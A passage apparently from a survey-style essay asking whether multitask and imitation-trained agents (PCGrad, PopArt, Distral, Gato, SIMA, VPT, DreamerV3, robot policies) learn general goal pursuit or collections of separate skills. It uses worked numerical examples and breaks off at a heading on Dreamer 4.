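Suppose a network has two weights and trains on two tasks, whose gradients are g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1). Their dot product is −1, so they conflict. Ordinary training adds the two gradients and steps along (0, 1). A task's progress is roughly the dot product of the step with its own gradient, so task 1 gains nothing and task 2 gains 1.

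Yu and colleagues propose a method called PCGrad (projecting conflicting gradients). Before adding the gradients, it removes from each one the part that opposes the other:

g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂

In this example g₁′ is (0.5, 0.5), and the same rule turns g₂ into (0, 1). Their sum is (0.5, 1.5), which gives task 1 a gain of 0.5 and still gives task 2 a gain of 1. Some of this improvement comes from the longer step, which has length 1.58 instead of 1. If we shorten the step to length 1, the gains are 0.32 and 0.63. PCGrad therefore spreads progress more evenly between the tasks, but the total gain is slightly lower for the same distance moved.

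Yu and colleagues don't think conflict between task gradients is harmful by itself, because the sum of the gradients is still the right direction for reducing the average loss. They expect damage when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss curves sharply. The larger gradient then dominates the step, which helps its own task less and hurts the other task more than one would estimate from the gradients alone.

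On Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as pressing a button, one network trained with PCGrad learned all ten tasks in a small set and about 70% of a set of 50. Ordinary joint training learned fewer than half of the tasks in either set. Separate networks eventually did as well as PCGrad, but needed about 2 million more samples for the ten tasks and 15 million more for the 50. The shared network evidently had the capacity to learn many more tasks than ordinary training had taught it.

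PCGrad is hard to justify in general, though. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step. PCGrad also works well only if it projects the gradients in random order, which suggests that removing the "conflicting" part of a gradient may not always be right.

### Tasks with bigger scores

One task can also hinder learning on another just because its scores are larger. In the REINFORCE rule, each update is proportional to G − b, the difference between the actual and the expected return. Suppose returns typically vary by 500 points in one game and by 2 points in another. An unusually good attempt at the first game will then change the weights about 250 times as much as an equally unusual attempt at the second.

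Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, correct for this by keeping a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the returns in each game. They replace the return G with

(G − μ) / σ

so that a result one standard deviation above average counts as 1 in every game. Because μ and σ keep changing, PopArt also adjusts the last layer of the network that predicts returns, which keeps its predictions the same when converted back into points.

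Hessel and colleagues trained one network on 57 Atari games without telling it which game it was playing. With PopArt and the games' original scores, its median score was 107% of a human player's. Without PopArt, the median was 0.3%, and the network learned nothing in at least half the games. An older method, which limits the size of each reward, raised the median without PopArt to about 60%. But limiting rewards changes the objective, because the agent then tries to collect as many rewards as possible, however small.

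PopArt gives the network a separate prediction of returns for each game, which adds some capacity. To check whether this explained the improvement, the team added the separate predictions without rescaling the returns, and the network did slightly worse than it had without them. The main problem was that the games score on different scales, although someone who saw only the 0.3% result might have concluded that Atari games need incompatible skills.

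### Sharing habits through a common policy

Distral, the method that Teh and colleagues introduce, lets tasks share behaviour without forcing them to share one policy. Each task has its own policy πᵢ, and a common policy π₀ learns to imitate all of them. Each task's policy then pays a penalty for departing from the common one:

c × log(πᵢ(a | s) / π₀(a | s))

Here s is the agent's situation, a is the action it takes, and c sets the strength of the penalty. If a task's policy gives an action a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.12c when the common policy gives it 0.8, and about 2.20c when the common policy gives it only 0.1. Some versions also add a term that encourages exploration.

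In a simple test, the agent had to reach goals in two rooms joined by a corridor, and each task had a different goal location. Distral learned faster than training on each task separately. Its common policy learned to keep moving in the same direction along the corridor, which usually brings the agent to the other room. That policy received the agent's position, previous action and previous reward, but not the goal's location, so the tasks helped each other through a habit that is useful for many goals without representing any of them.

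Teh and colleagues also ran experiments on three sets of 3D tasks. In eight mazes, ordinary joint training was unstable, and some runs learned well and then got worse, which they attribute to interference between tasks. Distral learned faster and more reliably. The eight laser-tag tasks differed much more from one another. On these, the best conventional method was to train a separate network for each task, and Distral did not significantly improve on it.

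On the separate-skills view, sharing a network should help less when tasks have less in common. But an agent with a general way of pursuing goals would also need different movement skills for different tasks. For example, some of the laser-tag tasks required jumping, which practice at reasoning about goals wouldn't necessarily teach.

### The case for simply adding up the losses

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, doubt that conflicting gradients usually need special treatment. They compared PCGrad and several similar methods with simply summing the tasks' losses, on image-recognition tasks and on Meta-World. When summing the losses, they also used some standard improvements from single-task training, which for Meta-World were a larger store of past experience, a penalty on large weights and better reward normalisation.

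None of the special methods consistently beat the plain sum. On the 50 Meta-World tasks, PCGrad's average was slightly but not significantly higher, and PCGrad took more than a week to train, compared with about 15 hours for the plain sum. Kurin and colleagues believe that the plain sum did badly in Yu and colleagues' experiments because the rewards were not normalised. If so, the apparent problem of conflicting gradients was largely the problem that PopArt addresses.

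They suggest that the special methods had seemed useful because they reduce overfitting. In one experiment, a network had to answer 40 yes-or-no questions about photographs of celebrities. Without safeguards against overfitting, minimizing the plain sum of the task losses quickly brought every task's training loss close to its lowest possible value, so conflict between tasks had not stopped the network from fitting all 40 at once.

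The evidence for this explanation comes mainly from image tasks, where the training data are fixed, and it may apply less well to reinforcement learning. Kurin and colleagues call the explanation partial and accept that the plain sum may fail in settings they did not test. They also compared only ways of training one network jointly, so their results can't show whether a shared network does better than separate ones.

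### Whether larger networks remove the problem

If tasks compete for limited capacity, a larger network should relieve the competition. *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (Nauman, Cygan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with value functions of up to a billion weights. A *value function* is a network that predicts the return from taking a given action in a given situation, and many algorithms train the policy to choose actions that the value function rates highly. Enlarging a standard value function alone made performance worse. Nauman and colleagues avoided this with a more stable network design, a loss that is less sensitive to differences in reward size, and a learned code that identifies each task.

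With these changes, the shared networks did at least as well as single-task specialists, and often better. On 20 difficult tasks for a simulated humanoid, one network matched the best single-task agents with a fortieth of the weight updates, although it learned from the experience of all 20 tasks. In another comparison, enlarging the value function stopped improving single-task agents at about 64 million weights but was still improving the multitask agent past 250 million.

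Gradient conflicts also became rarer as the networks grew. This happened in single-task training too, which suggests that some conflicts are not caused by differences between tasks.

More tasks helped as well. Nauman and colleagues trained a humanoid on three, six or nine tasks. Training on more tasks improved its performance on the three tasks shared by all the runs and, after further training, on three new ones. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling* (2025) offers one possible reason. It finds that training on more tasks reduces large networks' tendency to lose their ability to learn.

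However, good transfer can come from reusing an existing skill. Nauman and colleagues trained a robot hand to manipulate 85 shapes and then tested it on 29 new ones. They kept the weights fixed, tried task codes from training and used the code that worked best. The hand succeeded more than 90% of the time, so treating a new object like a familiar one was enough for most of them.

It would be more interesting if tasks shared planning. *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2025) describes Newt, a single system trained on 200 tasks with many kinds of simulated body. Newt plans with a *world model*, a network that predicts what Newt's actions will lead to. The paper reports that Newt outperforms a set of strong alternatives and adapts quickly to unseen tasks.

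Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether the planning was responsible. Their system, MR.Q, also learns to predict what will happen next, but it uses this only to improve its internal representation of the situation, not to plan. On the same 200 tasks, MR.Q learned faster than Newt at first, and the two finished at about the same level. On 28 held-out tasks, MR.Q's average normalised score was 0.13 before any further training, compared with 0.09 for Newt. After 200,000 steps of practice on each task, the scores were 0.62 and 0.55.

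So one network can do well on 200 tasks without a built-in planner. MR.Q might still have learned some planning, and scores alone can't rule that out. Most of the tasks involve movement and control, and Obando-Ceron and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings extend to long-horizon tasks, where planning should matter more.

Their experiments also show why making a network larger isn't enough. In tests on two simulated robots, a larger network brought little or no benefit unless it also learned to predict. In multitask training, a version without the predictive part had many more inactive units in its value function, so more of its capacity went unused.

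A good average can also hide lower scores on some tasks. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) compares one network trained on 26 Atari games with 26 specialists, and the shared network has a higher mean score but a lower median. For instance, if three specialists score 50, 60 and 70 and a shared network scores 45, 55 and 200, the mean rises from 60 to 100 while the median falls from 60 to 55. A lower median means that the shared network scored worse on at least one game. Larger networks seem to reduce interference between tasks when the training method suits them, but they haven't eliminated it.

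### Variety and further learning in Banyan

All these experiments train agents on a fixed set of tasks. In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that keeps training as its tasks change. They built a grid world called Banyan, in which the agent makes a goal object by following a recipe. For example, it might combine objects A and B to get C, transform C into D, then combine D with E.

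Seth and colleagues can vary three things separately:

- the layout, meaning the walls and the starting positions of the objects
- the particular objects that fill a recipe
- the structure of the recipe, meaning which steps it has and how they depend on each other

The agent sees the whole grid and a description of the goal object, but not the recipe. The rules for combining objects are the same in every task, so the agent can learn them during training. It earns 1 for making the goal object and loses 1 if it wastes a needed object on a wrong combination.

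In the first experiment, agents trained on one collection of tasks and then switched to another. The measure of interest was the drop in performance at the switch:

Δ = success at the start of the new collection − success at the end of the old one

Greater variety in the first collection brought Δ closer to zero, whether it was in layouts, objects or recipe structures. The result for recipe structures is the most relevant to general goal pursuit, because a new structure requires steps in a different order. Training on more structures also improved agents' performance on the first collection after they had moved on, whereas training on more layouts or objects made no visible difference.

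An agent that could work backwards from a goal through the rules it had learned would produce this result. An agent that had learned which objects usually go together might also produce it, since the rules never changed.

The second experiment trained the agents on ten collections in a row, each combining n layouts with n recipe structures. When n was 16, the success rate at the end of each collection rose from about 0.69 on the first to 0.94 on the tenth. When n was 256, it rose only from 0.79 on the third to 0.81 on the tenth. The agents started each new collection about as well as they had finished the last, but improved little while training on it.

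This could partly be due to a lack of practice. A collection has 65,536 combinations when n is 256, compared with 256 when n is 16, so the same amount of training gives each combination much less practice. But the high-variety agents were still learning something, because their success on the first collection rose from about 0.77 to 0.93 while they trained only on the other nine.

The agents did better on tasks they had left long ago than on tasks they had just been practising. An agent with one fully general procedure should handle both about equally well. The agents had probably kept some knowledge specific to the first collection, and later training improved the general skills they used with it. Seth and colleagues suggest that what an agent learns early may bias what it can learn later.

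The problem remained with larger networks, a transformer, replay of old tasks, and a method designed to keep networks able to learn. Giving each collection its own output layer didn't help, and it removed the improvement on old tasks. The same pattern appeared in Kinetix, a physics simulation with randomly generated tasks. Seth and colleagues tried these remedies one at a time, so a combination might work. Most settings in the ten-collection experiment had only three training runs, and all the worlds were simple. Still, the results are a reason for caution about AdA. DeepMind tested it with its weights fixed, so its fast adaptation in memory doesn't show that a network can go on learning new kinds of task through further training.

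### From interference to goal pursuit

The corridor with a sphere at the right-hand end and a cube at the left shows how little gradient conflict can reveal about what a network is learning. Suppose the robot's policy has two weights, a and b, and the log-odds of stepping right instead of left are

a + b × g

where g is 1 when the goal is the sphere and −1 when it is the cube. Both weights start at 0, so the robot is equally likely to go either way. The gradient is (0.5, 0.5) for the sphere task and (−0.5, 0.5) for the cube task. Their dot product is zero, so they don't conflict. Training raises b, and the robot learns to walk to whichever object g names.

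If the programmer instead codes the cube as 0, its gradient becomes (−0.5, 0). The dot product is now −0.25, so the gradients conflict, even though the corridor, the objects and the correct actions haven't changed. Without the weight b, the policy couldn't use the goal, and the two gradients would cancel completely. Conflict therefore doesn't show that the tasks need separate skills, because it can come from how a programmer describes the goals or from a network that can't yet tell the tasks apart.

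The absence of conflict is no better evidence for general goal pursuit. The trained robot might be pursuing a supplied goal, or it might have one routine for walking right, another for walking left and a switch between them. In a network with two weights, these descriptions are equivalent. They could differ in a larger network, but tasks there can help each other just by sharing vision, balance or a habit of walking straight down corridors.

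A more informative experiment would use two sets of tasks that share no objects, controls or physics but require the same kind of means-end reasoning. Seth and colleagues already have most of what this needs, since they also built recipe tasks in a world where the agent moves objects by bumping into them. An experimenter could train one network on long recipes in Banyan and another on single-step tasks there, then train both on long recipes in the second world. If the first network learned much faster, a natural explanation would be that it had carried over a procedure for working out intermediate steps, because practice at moving around or recognising objects should help both networks about equally.

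## Whether imitation produces goal pursuit in Gato and SIMA

The agents discussed so far mostly learned from reward, so their training favoured whatever got results. Gato and the first SIMA learned by imitation, which takes no account of results. If they pursue goals, they probably learned to do so from the people or programs they copied.

### How Gato turns everything into one sequence

Gato puts all its inputs and outputs into a single sequence of tokens, but encodes each kind differently. Pieces of text are numbered from 0 to 31,999. Images are split into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which a small network converts into vectors. Button presses are already whole numbers. Continuous values, such as the torque on a robot's joint, are compressed into the range −1 to 1 if necessary, then assigned to one of 1,024 equal bins, numbered from 32,000. A torque of 0.25 is 62.5% of the way along that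 range, so it becomes token 32,640.

Each time step adds an observation, a separator and an action to the sequence. When Gato plays, it produces the action one token at a time, and a program decodes and carries it out, which leads to the next observation. Gato's context window holds 1,024 tokens. Sourbut (2022) estimates in *Gato's generalisation* that this covers about 50 frames of an Atari game, so Gato has no record of a plan it began much earlier unless the screen still shows signs of it.

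Reed and colleagues scored Gato on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert it imitated scores 100. Gato scored above 50 on more than 450 of its 604 tasks, or about three quarters. It also beat the human benchmark on 23 Atari games, although a specialist version trained only on Atari did better.

### Many policies in one network

Online, one machine-learning researcher compared Gato to a folder of all the specialist policies plus a script that chooses which one to run, so that prompting Gato would be like picking a file. Sourbut, who deliberately argued the sceptical side, suggested that a network might come to work this way because different tasks have recognisably different inputs. The early layers could identify the task, and the later ones could switch to behaviour learned more or less separately.

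Gato has about two million weights per task, which is enough for this. Sourbut points out that DQN, an earlier DeepMind system, learned each Atari game with a network of just over a million weights.

The main reply to the view that Gato is just a collection of separate policies is that such a collection wouldn't get better at one task by adding a policy for another. Reed and colleagues tested whether training on some tasks helped with others by keeping four tasks out of training. They pretrained several versions of a smaller Gato, with 364 million weights, on different parts of the data. They then fine-tuned each version on demonstrations of a held-out task and compared it with a network that had no pretraining.

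| Held-out task | Pretraining on tasks from the same domain | Pretraining on text and images only |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | Helped | No benefit |
| Assembling parts with a robot arm | Helped | Made results worse |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world | Helped | Helped |
| Atari boxing | Made results worse | Made results worse |

Pretraining on all the data worked best on the pole task and, by a smaller margin, on the robot arm task. Gato therefore gained something from sharing one network across tasks, which counts against the folder comparison.

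However, shared perception explains the table better than a shared way of pursuing goals. Reed and colleagues suggest that captioned images helped with the apples because that world looks fairly natural, and that boxing gained nothing because it looks so different from the other data. We might expect an agent with a general procedure for reaching goals to learn boxing faster too, though it couldn't use the procedure if it misread the screen.

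Four tasks is also a very small sample, and Gato needed extra training for all of them. Its memory was too short to hold a useful demonstration of a new task, so the experiments don't show whether it could have learned one from a prompt. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) concludes that Gato did not yet fully benefit from its shared framework, but notes the hope that a larger version would generalise much better.

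### What SIMA carried from game to game

SIMA provides stronger evidence of transfer because its designers held out whole environments. Abi Raad and colleagues first compared the full agent with specialists, each trained on recordings from a single environment. The full agent did 67% better on average, and significantly better in all seven environments tested. A gain of that size would raise a 30% success rate to 50%.

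They also trained agents on every environment except one, then tested them on the missing one. According to Google DeepMind's summary, these agents averaged roughly 90% of the specialists' score. They were better than the specialists at skills that many games share, such as going down a hill or picking up an object of a given colour, but worse at actions peculiar to the game being tested.

Some of the agents tested in an environment left out of their training had image-processing components that had already trained on pictures from it. This wasn't true for Goat Simulator 3, where the agent new to the game still performed about as well as the specialist. But the team had relatively few recordings of that game, so the specialist may have been easy to match.

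On a set of tasks in No Man's Sky, experienced players succeeded 60% of the time and SIMA 34%. The human score is low partly because judges failed any player or agent that did something irrelevant first, even if it then completed the task. In the research environments, many tasks ended in failure as soon as the agent touched the wrong object. These rules make it harder to succeed by luck, but agents also get little credit for recovering from a mistake, which would be some of the best evidence of goal pursuit.

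SIMA's designers also had to strengthen the effect of its instructions. At each step the network scores the possible actions twice, with and without the instruction, and the program combines the results:

score = with + λ × (with − without)

Suppose the instruction is to turn left, and the log-odds of turning left are 1 with the instruction and −0.5 without it. If λ is 1, the combined log-odds are 2.5, which raises the probability of turning left from 0.73 to 0.92. Without this adjustment, SIMA did noticeably worse, though still much better than an agent that never received instructions. This is probably because a cloned network partly predicts what players usually do in a given place, whatever their instructions.

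### What a good copy would have to represent

The best argument for expecting goal pursuit from imitation is that goals help to predict behaviour. Suppose a demonstrator starts in the middle of a corridor and heads for a prize that is equally likely to be at either end. The demonstrator knows where the prize is, and steps towards it 90% of the time. After one step to the right, the probability that the prize is on the right is 0.9, so the next step will also be to the right with probability

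0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

A network that uses this evidence has an average loss of about 0.47 on the second step, compared with 0.69 for one that always predicts 50–50, so training favours networks that infer where the demonstrator is going. With thousands of demonstrators pursuing different goals, a general representation of goals might be the most efficient way to predict them all. In this corridor, though, the network only needs to count steps left and right.

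The same inference can go wrong when the network acts for itself. It has no information about where the prize is, so its first step is random. If that step is to the right, the network treats it as a move by someone who knew where the prize was, and assigns a 90% probability to the prize being on the right. It will usually keep walking right, which would look like determined goal pursuit from outside, but the prize will be on the left half the time. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega et al., 2021) calls this error a delusion, in which an agent mistakes its own actions for evidence about the task.

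Delusions arise only when something hidden from the network affects both the demonstrator's actions and what happens next. An instruction removes much of the problem by naming the goal, but it may not remove all of it, because a player told to go to a spaceship may remember where the ship is. Ortega and colleagues propose training the network to treat its own actions as interventions, so that it learns about the task only from their effects. In the corridor example, its confidence would stay at 50% until it saw what was at one end.

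A copy that knows the goal can still fail through *compounding error*. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) describes a bound that Ross and Bagnell derived in 2010. It assumes that the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same situation, and that the copy has a probability ε of getting that action wrong. If a task lasts H steps, each worth at most one unit of reward, the copy's expected shortfall is at most about

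min(H, εH²)

H is squared because a mistake can happen at any of the H steps and, at worst, the agent then loses all the reward from the remaining ones. If ε is 0.001, the bound is 10 units for a task of 100 steps, but the full 1,000 units for a task of 1,000 steps.

This worst case assumes that the copy never gets back on track. If it could always recover within ten steps, the expected loss over 1,000 steps would be only about 10 units, because it would make about one mistake and lose at most ten units from it. SIMA's ten-second instructions keep H fairly small, so they hardly test whether SIMA can recover from mistakes.

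*From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) reports this weakness in a later agent that plays games, controls robots and operates software. Imitation made the agent capable but rarely robust to its own mistakes, which the paper attributes partly to a lack of varied data. A classic remedy is DAgger, which *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced and tested on a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros. The learner acts, an expert labels the situations it gets into with the right actions, and the learner trains on those as well, so it also learns to recover by imitation. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that in the worst case no algorithm, including DAgger, can avoid quadratic growth without further assumptions.

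### Asking for a high score

Some policies fall between imitation and reward training because they imitate recorded actions but take a desired score as an input. A Decision Transformer learns from sequences of the form

R₁, o₁, a₁, R₂, o₂, a₂, …

where o is an observation, a is an action, and R is the total reward that the recorded player collected from that point on. *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025) explains that a person then chooses a target return for the trained network, which predicts the action that would go with it. This makes it a goal-conditioned policy whose goal is a number.

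*Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Lee, Nachum and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to dozens of Atari games, training a network on recordings of play at many levels of skill. The network's input puts each observation before the return and also includes the latest reward, so the network can predict which returns are likely in its current situation. The program then shifts that prediction towards the higher returns. For example, suppose 90% of the recordings that pass through a situation end with 10 points and the rest end with 100. A network that simply imitated these recordings would play like the better players 10% of the time. If the program multiplies the weight on 100 points by 150, the network will play like them about 94% of the time.

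Asking the network for a different score changes its behaviour, which looks more like goal pursuit. But the network is still predicting what players did before they got that score, and doing the same isn't always the best way to score highly on average. Suppose a safe move always earns 6 points, while a risky one earns 10 points one time in five and otherwise nothing. Every recorded 10 followed the risky move, so a network asked for 10 will make that move and average 2 points. An agent trying to score as much as possible would choose the safe move.

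### Adding reward to robots trained by imitation

Robotics allows more direct comparisons between the two kinds of training. Many robots now use *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Like SIMA, these models learn mainly from demonstrations.

In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models follow a changed goal or repeat what they practised. They changed the scene or the instruction for a version of the model π0.5 fine-tuned on simulated manipulation tasks. In 69% of 381 attempts, the model carried out its original task, another practised task or a mixture. The share was 87% when they excluded changes under which familiar behaviour could still be right.

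In nine attempts, the researchers swapped the objects' positions and also shifted them slightly. Each time, the arm adjusted to the shift but reached for whatever was now in the target's old place. The robot was therefore correcting its aim by sight, not just replaying fixed movements, even as it pursued the wrong object. This is much as the separate-skills view would predict.

Reward can make cloned policies more robust. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained another model, OpenVLA, to put objects into containers, using either demonstrations or reinforcement learning. The two methods worked equally well with unfamiliar tables and textures. Reinforcement learning worked moderately better with new objects and newly worded instructions, and much better with new positions and disturbances.

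That last group of tests includes one where the object moves partway through the task. We would expect an agent that steers towards an outcome to cope with this. But trial and error also exposes a network to its own mistakes, so it could learn more corrections without representing the outcome.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Ways to Succeed*, found evidence that reward mostly brings out abilities that imitation has already produced. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate of one cloned policy from 41% to 75%, and of another from 52% to 77%. They also gave the first policy up to 256 attempts from each of 32 starting points, both before and after reinforcement learning. The policy needed far fewer attempts to succeed at least once after reinforcement learning, but the gap narrowed as the number of attempts grew. The original policy could often do the task, but unreliably.

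The training also made the robot's behaviour more uniform overall but its successes more varied. Li and colleagues encouraged this variety further by adding a bonus for succeeding in unusual ways. On a real two-armed robot, this raised success under changed conditions to 73.3%, from 64.1% with ordinary reinforcement learning. Having several ways to reach an outcome is part of goal pursuit, but a collection of routines can also provide them. Most of these tests changed the conditions of familiar tasks rather than introducing new tasks.

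Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, varied the number of training tasks from 1 to 144 and tested π0.5 on picking up objects in unfamiliar scenes, including objects it had not practised with. They compared three ways of learning from the robot's own attempts:

- The first imitated only the successful attempts.
- The second left the policy unchanged but trained a value function, here called a *critic*. The policy proposed 32 possible movements, and the program carried out the one the critic rated highest.
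- The third used a critic to train the policy itself.

Practice on a single task made the robot worse at picking up new objects. With more tasks, the methods that used a critic improved success by up to 58 percentage points in new scenes and 39 points with new objects. Imitating successful attempts helped much less, even though it also used reward to choose its examples, so the critic methods' advantage came from learning to predict which actions would work. One of the critic methods also searches for high-scoring actions, but the researchers built that search in, as AlphaZero's programmers did.

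The improvement also depended on how similar the objects were. Under the second method, success with wine bottles rose from 24% to 44%, mainly after the training set grew to include bottle-like objects such as soap dispensers. On LIBERO, a benchmark whose tasks differ more from one another, Korniak and colleagues found forgetting but no comparable gains on new tasks. These results are good evidence that reward helps related skills transfer, but weaker evidence that it produces a general way of reaching goals.

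Better demonstrations can also make a policy more flexible without any reward. Chen and colleagues trace the replayed movements to training data in which each instruction nearly always went with the same kind of movement. A network could fit that data by using the instruction alone and ignoring where objects were. On a real robot arm, they compared training on 400 demonstrations in one layout with training on 400 spread over four layouts, where the same instruction required different reaches. With objects in new positions, the policy trained on one layout succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts, and the policy trained on four succeeded in 30. A version that learned from contrasting layouts together in each update succeeded in 35.

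In simulation, much of the advantage from contrasting demonstrations remained after standard reinforcement learning, so reward training evidently didn't make up for all of the missing variety. If the familiar movement almost always works in training, neither imitation nor reward does much to make a network search for another.

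## Whether agents can hold a goal over thousands of steps in Minecraft

Most of the tasks described so far last from a few seconds to a few minutes, too short to show whether an agent can keep to a goal for long. In Minecraft, researchers have settled on a task that takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. On the separate-skills view, an agent should fail at a task this long unless something else puts its routines in the right order.

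### From wood to diamond

Players in Minecraft have no assigned goal. They start with nothing in a randomly generated world made of blocks, which they can break, collect and turn into other things. Researchers therefore have to choose a goal, usually obtaining a diamond, which is rare and lies deep underground.

Getting a diamond requires a fixed chain of tools. The player first hits a tree until it yields logs, then turns the logs into planks, and the planks into sticks and a crafting table. At the table, planks and sticks make a wooden pickaxe, which can mine stone. The player uses the stone to make a better pickaxe, which can mine iron ore, and a furnace, which smelts the ore into ingots. Three ingots and two sticks make an iron pickaxe, which the player needs to mine a diamond.

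An agent acting at random would almost never break off even one log. With a mouse and keyboard, this takes about 60 attack actions in a row, and *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) puts the chance of doing so at random at one in 2⁶⁰, or about one in 10¹⁸.

*The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2019) made obtaining a diamond the contest task, with a high reward for the diamond and smaller rewards for the items needed to get it. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games* (2021) trained a separate agent for each intermediate item, an approach that had done well in the contests. In such a system, the agent that chops wood needs no information about diamonds. An episode can therefore last thousands of steps and end with a diamond even though no agent held a goal for more than a few minutes, so we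 have to ask what determined each next step in any system that finds diamonds.

### Copying players, then rewarding items

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to train an agent on the huge number of Minecraft videos online, but the videos don't record which keys the players pressed. So they paid people to play while a program logged their actions, and used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a network to infer each action from the frames before and after it. Inferring an action this way is much easier than predicting what a player will do next. If the view swings left between two frames, for example, the player must have moved the mouse left. The network got 90.6% of key presses right.

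The team used it to label about 70,000 hours of online video, then trained a policy to imitate the labelled play. The policy could chop trees and sometimes made a crafting table, at a rate of 0.19 per hour, compared with 5.44 for the hired players. Further imitation training on videos of the early part of the game improved the policy somewhat, and reinforcement learning over about 1.4 million ten-minute episodes then improved it far more.

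This last stage could easily have destroyed what imitation had taught. An agent that is still learning to collect logs never has any iron ore, so its ability to use a furnace earns nothing, and training may overwrite that ability before it becomes useful. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues kept a frozen copy of the imitation-trained policy, π₀, and penalised the new policy π for departing from it, much as Distral does:

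ρ × Σ π₀(a) log(π₀(a) / π(a))

The sum runs over the available actions, and ρ is the penalty's strength. Suppose the frozen policy opens a furnace 10% of the time in some situation. If the new policy opens it 5% of the time, the sum is about 0.02. At 0.1%, it is about 0.37, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The penalty therefore allows moderate changes but strongly discourages the new policy from abandoning anything that players sometimes do. By the stated schedule, ρ fell from 0.2 to about 0.03 over 4,000 rounds of updates, which let the agent move further from human habits once it had learned to earn reward.

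The finished agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. An agent trained without the penalty never obtained anything beyond logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. An agent that began reinforcement learning with random weights earned almost no reward.

Human players who were trying to make a diamond pickaxe obtained these three items in 57%, 15% and 12% of episodes. The agent found diamonds at least as often as they did, but it went on to make the pickaxe in only about one in eight of the episodes where it found diamonds, while most people who found diamonds made one. The agent may have run out of time to find the three diamonds it needed, so this isn't clear evidence that it lacked the longer-term goal.

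The videos and the reward both helped the agent with the order of the steps. Players in the videos already followed the chain, and the agent was rewarded for 15 kinds of item along it, from 1/20 for a plank to 8 for a diamond pickaxe. The reward covered materials in the quantities a player would need, such as three iron ingots.

In a separate experiment, the team trained a version on the players' spoken commentary so it could take instructions. They gave it materials for a stone pickaxe and asked for a wooden one, but it often made the stone one. This version had not gone through reinforcement learning. Like SIMA, it seems to have relied partly on what players usually do next.

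### Learning from scratch in imagination

DreamerV3 learned without human gameplay data. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature* in 2025) describes the algorithm, which trains three networks together. The first is a world model, like Newt's, which learns from the agent's own experience. The second is the actor, or policy, which trains on events and rewards that the world model predicts, 15 steps at a time. The third is the critic, which estimates how much reward would follow after those 15 steps, so that the actor can also learn from later consequences.

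When the agent plays, it picks each action directly from the actor network, without searching through possible futures. As with MR.Q, any planning would have to happen inside the network and couldn't be detected from scores.

All ten training runs found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, which no algorithm had previously done without human data or a specially designed sequence of lessons. By the end of training, though, the agents found diamonds in only 0.4% of episodes. Agents earned 1 point for each of 12 items, and their average score was 9.1, which corresponds roughly to making a furnace. The best of the other algorithms tested scored 7.1. The game was easier than the one Baker and colleagues used, because blocks broke faster and the agent could craft an item with a single action.

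*World Models* (2026), a survey, treats these diamonds as the best illustration of long-horizon credit assignment, working out which early actions led to a much later reward. But Hafner and colleagues rewarded the agent the first time it obtained each item on the way to the diamond. They also gave it a list of the items it had held so far in the episode, which showed which rewards were still available. This list works a little like a goal input that updates itself.

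### How far ahead a reward reaches

The discount factor shows how much these intermediate rewards matter. DreamerV3 uses γ = 0.997, so a reward t steps away has a weight of 0.997ᵗ. That weight falls to one half when

t = log 0.5 / log 0.997 ≈ 231

Minecraft runs at 20 steps per second, so with a discount factor of 0.997 per step, a reward loses half its weight for every 11.5 seconds of delay. A reward one minute away has a weight of 0.027, and a diamond 24,000 steps away has a weight of about 5 × 10⁻³². Baker and colleagues used a higher discount factor of 0.999, which still halves the weight every 35 seconds.

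When a reward's weight is very small, the differences it makes to the agent's return are too small to affect training in practice. In principle, the agent could still pursue the reward, because reaching it sooner would always be better. DreamerV3 avoids magnifying small returns, since that would also magnify noise, and it adds a small bonus for keeping the agent's actions varied. A reward more than about 2,700 steps (two and a quarter minutes) away has a weight below 0.0003, the multiplier on this bonus. If the diamond were the only reward, it would have almost no effect on how the agent learned to chop wood.

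Intermediate rewards solve this by dividing the chain into shorter stretches. The agent can learn to collect logs because logs earn reward, then to make planks because planks do. Some stretches still include steps that earn no reward themselves. An iron pickaxe needs three ingots, but DreamerV3 is rewarded only for the first, so the agent has to smelt two more to make the pickaxe. This is evidence of learning across unrewarded steps, but over a much shorter period than the whole episode.

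Recent work has made progress without item rewards. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) describes an agent called Mirror, which made an iron pickaxe in 8.6% of episodes after about 10 million steps. DreamerV3 did so in 1.7% after the same amount of training, even though it had item rewards and easier controls. Neither agent found a diamond in that time. A model that starts from video of people playing can still learn the order of the steps from the video, so removing item rewards takes away only one of the two kinds of help.

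### A list of instructions for Dreamer 4

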